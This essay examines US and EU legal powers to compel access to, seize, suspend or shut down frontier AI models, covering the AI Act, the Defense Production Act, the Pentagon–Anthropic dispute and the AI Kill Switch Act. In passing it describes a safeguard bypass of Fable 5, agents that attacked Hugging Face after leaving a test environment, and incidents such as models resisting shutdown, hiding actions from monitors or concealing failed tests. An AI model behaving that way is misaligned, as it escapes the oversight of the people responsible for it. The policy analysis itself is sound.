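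Suppose a developer's own tests show that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus. In California, the developer would include the finding in its next confidential summary of risks from internal use. It would have no incident to report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. No American statute appears to name an agency that would take the model if the developer wanted to give it up. But negligence law gives the developer a reason to secure the weights or delete them, because the developer would struggle to justify leaving a model it knows is dangerous on a poorly guarded server.

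An owner can still lose a system under laws that aren't specific to AI. Police with a warrant can copy files, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a court order a convicted hacker to forfeit property used in the crime. That property could include servers and perhaps model weights, but prosecutors would first have to prove the owner's intent.

### Compelled access in Europe

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines.

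*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess whether the developer is complying. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the request is sent. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request.

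The Commission used this power within weeks. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed the hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

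Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

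The article does not mention weights. Evaluators who use an API see how the model behaves with its safeguards on. With the weights, they could also remove its refusals, as a thief would, and study what happens inside it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft would have let the Commission request access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The rules are now in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Even if the Commission can get access to the weights, EU law requires it to act proportionately, so it would have to explain why its experts could not examine them on the developer's servers.

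Developers had already been cooperating. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, and Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. According to the same article, only about 40 people at the AI Office work on AI safety, so the Office cannot evaluate many models at once.

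A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the European Commission cannot send inspectors to seize servers in California, and a company could leave the European market instead of complying.

### A bill that would require the weights

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much more intrusive bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would have to take part and, on request, give the department materials that could include the model's code, training data and weights.

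No one could release a model, including as open weights, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit in the text, whereas California's $1 million is the maximum for each violation. The duty could also apply once a developer takes steps to begin a training run.

The department would run classified tests, including simulated attacks by experts, and give each developer a report on the risks. It would look for risks such as loss of control, deception of operators and usefulness to foreign adversaries. Within 360 days of enactment, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

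The bill fails to set a security standard for the weights the department would collect, a deadline for deleting them or a limit on using them for other purposes. A government store of the weights of every leading American model would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. The bill lets the department ask for less than a full copy, so the department could reduce this danger by testing models on the developers' machines. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

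### Access by agreement

Federal testing of AI models in the United States still depends on developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a release.

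Thirty days may be enough to test a model for known dangers such as hacking skills, but it is a short time to fix a serious problem, and by then the developer may have announced a launch date. The greater weakness is that companies can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting private outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see internal tests and unreleased models, which pre-release tests and published reports would not fully reveal. But the company would still decide what the evaluator could examine. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine when it asked them to review the Hugging Face attack.

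One advantage of voluntary testing is that engineers explain more to a partner than to an inspector who may fine them, and a small government team depends heavily on those explanations. An authority could keep this advantage while holding a compulsory power in reserve, as the Commission now does.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise American industry for the Korean War. The Act is the federal law most often suggested for making AI companies cooperate. The table sets out the relevant titles. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three surviving titles, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says Congress let the other four expire in 1953.

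| Title | What the president can do | What it could mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| I | Require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | It might have to supply a model or computing power |
| II, expired in 1953 | Requisition property | The government could have taken its servers, and perhaps its weights |
| III | Offer loans, purchases and subsidies | It could receive money, but need not accept any |
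| VII | Collect information and approve voluntary agreements between companies | It might have to answer questions; agreements can carry protection from antitrust claims |

Title II would have let a president take property outright. Title I only lets the government have its orders filled before those of other customers, and the company is still paid as a supplier and keeps its business.

President Biden applied the Act's information-gathering power to AI in October 2023. His executive order told companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. The order relied on a section of Title VII on studying the industrial base. A company that deliberately failed to comply faced a fine of at most $10,000, and the person responsible could also go to prison for up to a year. The Commerce Department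 proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

Critics argue that presidents have stretched the law far beyond its purpose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act* for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries while widening what counts as national defence. A safety report on a commercial chatbot is less clearly related to defence than tank production is, but the 2023 order was easier to justify than a subsidy because officials cannot tell whether a model matters to national defence without knowing what it can do.

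### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government came closest to forcing an AI developer to hand over a system in February 2026. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without those limits, and to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

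The Pentagon carried out only the second threat, so no court has decided whether Title I would have worked. The answer probably depends on how Anthropic limited Claude's use. If the limits were only contract terms, the government could argue that it was ordering the product Anthropic already sold. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse the prohibited tasks, the government would need a different model. The regulations under Title I let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which would give Anthropic a good argument against having to retrain Claude.

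Neither kind of order would have transferred ownership. Anthropic could have supplied the model as a service and kept the weights. The Act also protects companies from damages for harm that results from obeying an order, so someone injured by a model without safeguards might have no claim against its developer.

On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

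A federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August. The judge held that the statute behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not apply to a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

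The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and does not mention an adversary. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation made under this statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions.

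That reading is very broad. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could apply the same reasoning to any of them. Anthropic similarly argues in its 13 October petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The court's better argument is that a military that relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change what the model will do, whatever the supplier's motives.

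On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

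The designation shows that a government can put pressure on an owner without taking its property. A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose its other defence-industry customers as well as the Pentagon's contract. The designation did not make Anthropic hand anything over, and the ruling does not ban its products from the rest of the government.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's August text for a temporary funding law, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed that law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The powers therefore appear to be in force in early December, but they are due to expire within days.

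Powers under the Defense Production Act have lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones, though they can arguably still place orders under priority contracts they have already signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few sections never expire, including the protection from damages and the rules on voluntary agreements.

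A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president can now use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill, he would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This requirement would have made the February threat harder to carry out, though perhaps only slightly, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service had found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

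### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, but does not prohibit the taking. The president also needs legal authority to take property. The leading case on this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Truman's lawyers had not relied on the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, which they considered too slow, and Congress let that power expire in 1953.

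The Military Selective Service Act still contains a narrower seizure power. If a company refuses a priority order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, the president can take over its "plant, mine, or other facility". A data centre might count as a facility, but the power was designed for factories and would be poorly suited to a model with millions of civilian users.

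Weights are mainly a trade secret, so it also matters whether a trade secret counts as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that it does. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to sell them, and the agency could use some of the data when it considered competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

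- Before October 1972, no law promised to keep the data secret, so using or disclosing it took nothing from Monsanto.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law did promise secrecy for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After 1978, the law told companies in advance how the agency would use their data, and Monsanto chose to submit it anyway.

On this reasoning, if Congress passed S. 2938, a developer that then trained a model and submitted its weights knowing the rules would have a weak claim. Its claim would be stronger if it had trained the model years before the law passed, or if the government promised to keep the weights secret and then gave them to a competitor.

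*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes this less certain. The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, and defended the rule partly by citing *Monsanto*. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can withhold until growers give up their rights. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their hazards. A government that wanted weights without paying would argue that a frontier model is more like a pesticide than like raisins. Evidence that models can help make weapons would support that argument, but Monsanto had submitted only data about its product, while weights are the product itself.

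Compensation depends on what the owner loses rather than what the government gains. Suppose a model's secrecy is worth $10 billion to its developer. If the Department of Energy tests a copy and deletes it, the developer loses almost nothing. If the government keeps the copy and uses it instead of buying $200 million of services from the developer, the developer loses roughly the profit on those sales. If the government publishes the weights, it may owe most of the $10 billion.

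The government may owe nothing when it destroys something dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay the owners the value of the trees. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that had become an immediate danger, but it would be reluctant if the danger was only predicted and the prediction was disputed.

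European owners have similar protection. Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to deprive someone of property only in the public interest, under a law, and in return for fair compensation paid in good time.

### Compelled speech and fair procedure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, and some American courts have treated computer code as speech. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the demand before an appeal court could rule on that argument.

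A demand to retrain a model would raise the same issue, because engineers would have to create something their employer objected to. A demand to inspect existing weights in confidence is easier to justify, because it resembles an inspection of business records and nobody would think the developer was endorsing anything. Laws that require a company to publish its views on its product's dangers fall between the two. Courts usually accept them if the required statements are factual and uncontroversial.

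Owners are also entitled to a chance to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because a hotel that refused could be punished before anyone neutral had reviewed the request. S. 2938 contains no review procedure, and a developer that challenged a demand for its weights could owe $1 million for each day the case lasted. Congress could fix this fairly easily by suspending the fines while a judge considered the request.

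### Nuclear material, pathogens and secret inventions

American law already regulates other things that are both valuable and dangerous, in three quite different ways.

| | Nuclear material | Dangerous pathogens | Secret inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The government from 1946; private owners allowed since 1964 | The laboratory | The inventor |
| What the holder needs | A licence | Registration and security checks | Permission to publish or file abroad |
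| Whether the holder must give it up | The government can recapture it in a declared war or emergency | An unregistered diagnostic laboratory must transfer or destroy it | No, but the inventor must keep it secret |
| Compensation | Yes, for recapture | Generally none | Yes, for damage caused by secrecy or for government use |

Nuclear material is the clearest American example of state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new federal commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country. In 1954 Congress let private companies run reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964. Companies still need a licence to hold it, and the Act lets the government take it back, with compensation, if Congress declares a war or national emergency.

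State ownership of fissile material was easy to introduce in the United States in 1946 because the government had made nearly all of it during the war. Private companies made the leading AI models, so the government would have to buy them. It would also be harder to check that a company had handed everything over. Inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, but a company could surrender a model and secretly keep a copy without leaving a shortfall to detect.

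The pathogen rules come closest to requiring an owner to give something up without being asked. A laboratory that wants to keep certain dangerous germs or toxins, such as anthrax, must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not have to register, but it must report the discovery and normally has seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

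A similar rule for AI would make a developer report a model that crossed a defined danger threshold, then secure it to an approved standard, transfer it to an approved organisation or delete it. This seems the most useful of the three comparisons, because the government wouldn't have to own anything and companies that met the standard could keep their models. But no test for dangerous models is as reliable as the established laboratory test for anthrax. A developer that might have to delete a model within seven days, after spending a billion dollars on it, would also have a strong reason not to test it thoroughly. And a rushed deletion could destroy evidence that victims or investigators need.

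Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor keeps the invention and can claim compensation. Several thousand orders are in force. An equivalent order for AI would stop a developer from publishing a model's weights but still let the developer use the model. The existing Act is unlikely to help, because it applies only to patent applications, and developers protect their weights by keeping them secret.

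### Public ownership

S. 2938 would also require the Department of Energy to propose ways of dealing with artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", if it seems likely to arise. The bill would not nationalise anything itself. It defines superintelligence broadly as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

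One argument for public ownership is security. According to the Financial Times report of 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to keep out a major state's intelligence service. A government could move the weights to classified facilities and vet everyone who worked with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would eventually run the most advanced AI projects for roughly this reason.

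Another argument for public ownership is that a company with rivals and investors has reasons to release a model too early. A public owner would not need to earn a profit and could wait. It could also pay for harm that would bankrupt any company, and the public would receive any profits as well as bearing the risks.

Public ownership could nevertheless leave victims worse off. People can sue the federal government only as far as it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but rules out punitive damages and protects officials' policy judgments, which might include a decision to run a risky test. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow strict liability claims either, so a couple whose house was damaged by sonic booms from military aircraft could not recover on that basis. If the government owned the agents that attacked Hugging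 Face, the strict or punitive liability proposed for AI developers would not apply to it unless Congress changed the law. State reporting laws would also not bind a federal laboratory without Congress's consent.

A bigger danger of government ownership is that it concentrates power. In February the Pentagon demanded a model without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, there would have been no contract, refusal or lawsuit. Control by legislators might prevent abuse, but classified projects are hard for them to supervise. A company with competitors and a government with courts and critics can at least restrain each other.

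Public ownership would also not remove the pressure to hurry. A government racing a foreign rival might release or use a system just as early as a company would. The government would depend on the same engineers, who could leave, and it would have to pay them and the other shareholders a fair price for their shares. It could not recover weights that the company had already published or that someone had stolen.

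Governments can also take a share in a company or a veto over some of its decisions. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on its board. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A stake in an AI developer like the one in Intel would give the public some of the profits but little control over safety. A golden share could let the government veto the most important decisions, such as publishing model weights or moving them to another country, while the company remained liable for its systems. The government obtained its veto over U.S. Steel because the sale needed its approval, and it lacks that leverage over an AI developer that is not for sale.

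## Orders to suspend or shut down a system

A government can order a company to stop offering or running a dangerous model without taking ownership of it. The company keeps the weights, and the order usually costs the government nothing. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide with one letter, without a hearing or a new law from Congress.

### The letter of 12 June

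Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

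The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, Sacks said the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, three of which found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

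If those results are right, the order removed very little danger. But Anthropic ran the tests, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, which may be less than a determined attacker could get with the same method. Anthropic answers that it had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the method got past the safeguards only for requests within that margin. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its evidence.

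On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public, although it had more safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not millions of users. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. According to the Tunisian site Noqta (2026), Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

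### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a company that certain transactions need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that the breadth of the Anthropic directive was unprecedented.

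Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It could justify keeping Mythos 5 from a Chinese military intelligence service, but it hardly justifies denying access to a programmer in Canada. The second is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This is a better basis for a worldwide rule, but it still requires an export or a similar transfer of something the department can control.

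The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify an item that anyone needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. Even if the models count as technology, the department must show that Anthropic exports them when it answers users' prompts. Sending technology out of the country is an export, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

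| What the company does | What the foreign person gets | Whether it looks like an export |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a server abroad | A working copy of the model | Yes, if the rules control the weights |
| Lets a foreign engineer in San Francisco work directly with the weights | The technology itself | Probably a deemed export, on the same condition |
| Answers an ordinary prompt | Text | Doubtful |
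| Answers a prompt with working attack code | Possibly information needed to use a controlled item | Arguable for that answer |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

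The department's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, from which a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is still not a deemed export, and by the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not make every chat a release. The department would have a better case against an account that sent a million prompts to copy the model, but Lutnick made no such distinction in his letter.

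Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating a dangerous answer as controlled technology in its own right. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would justify blocking answers that contain attack code, but the letter restricted the models themselves, so it also covered harmless uses such as help with a job application. To defend the wider restriction, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

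Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for widely published software. But its best argument is that users never receive the software, which makes it hard to say that Anthropic has published it to them.

Export rules fit model weights much better, since whoever receives the weights has the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it planned to rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from their work, including any who could fix the safeguards.

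### One lawsuit and a rule about chips

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims soon after the government lifted the order. The court therefore never ruled on whether the department had exceeded its powers.

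Even if the order had stayed in force, Legion would have had difficulty challenging it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger generally has to show that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that its evidence was weak.

Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December. The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Five months after the House vote, the bill became evidence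 against the June order, because Congress would not need to add a power BIS already had.

On 16 November BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to chips and servers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to firms based in China and certain other countries. The rule avoids the June problem because it regulates the shipment of physical chips, but it does not settle whether using a model over the internet is an export. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, apparently leaving no general export control on model weights.

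### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in Europe

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to stop existing customers from using the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

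Every measure under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it must also have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern at EU level. The article sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is the most drastic measure. In practice, the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure would not work, because it has a duty to act proportionately.

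The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic's bargain with Lutnick was similar in substance, but the Commission would have to record such a bargain in a formal decision.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must state its exact reasons for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before imposing the measure, it must give the developer at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. The developer can then go to the EU's courts, but the measure normally stays in force while they consider the case.

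The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It wrote to more than 30 companies that month, but only to request information. Even a recall would apply only to the European market, so a developer could keep running the model in California.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

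The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company operates the system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that last condition would exclude a new model such as Fable 5, which earned nothing in 2025 because it did not yet exist. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

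A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts. For an agent, stopping the model matters most, because the agent has to call the model to choose each new step. The agent therefore stops when the model does, even if it is working inside somebody else's network, but any programs it has already installed there keep running.

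Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. These incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system and a model pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The last two don't require harm, so a coding agent hiding a failed test from its monitor might qualify, although any order to suspend or shut down the system would have to be proportionate.

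The department could issue an order only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". This would protect companies from orders based on speculation, but it would also stop officials from using the power when they have good evidence that a model is about to cause its first disaster. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order, because the known method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards came from researchers' tests.

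Its penalties run to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that defied an emergency order for 18 days, the length of the June suspension, could owe $360 million. But a company whose model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year receives over $20 million a day from it, so the fine alone might not be enough to make the company obey. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

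The main criticism is that the bill would miss incidents like the one that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. The department could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left, and that OpenAI was already selling one of the two models. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. The bill would also not cover an unreleased model, however dangerous it was.

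H.R. 9917 was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it if it lapses.

### Copies that an order cannot reach

All of these powers depend on a company that controls the running model and has something to lose. They do not reach copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that nobody can practically contain the worldwide distribution of published weights. H.R. 9917 would not cover a developer that only published weights, because it would offer no hosted service. The bill could cover a large company that hosted someone else's open-weight model, but not small companies that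 did the same, however many there were.

A stolen copy would also keep running. Authorities could still ask a cloud company to shut down the servers running it, if they could find them. This might work for a large model, which needs expensive hardware that relatively few companies can supply. It would not work against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

American orders also have little effect on foreign developers. On the day Fable 5 returned, Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. A government can keep a foreign company's service out of its market, and the EU's recall power covers any developer that sells in the EU, but neither stops the model from running in the developer's home country. Chip controls can slow foreign developers, but only over years, and they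 don't affect a model that is already running.

These limits weaken the case for suspending a model whose abilities are already widely available. They matter little when the target is a model far ahead of the others, or a company's own agents in the middle of an attack, because in both cases the dangerous copies may all be on one company's machines.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

| | June 2026 export letter | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
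|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | European Commission | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Chance to respond first | None required | At least ten working days, unless urgent | None required |
| Challenge | Narrow court review | EU courts | Petition to the department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
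| Automatic end date | None | None | None |

Speed is the strongest argument for letting a minister decide alone. A way to get past a model's safeguards can spread online within hours, and a public hearing before the order would publicise it. Officials may also have intelligence that they cannot show the company. In the June case, if Sacks's account is right, the government first asked the company to fix the problem voluntarily, and the company refused.

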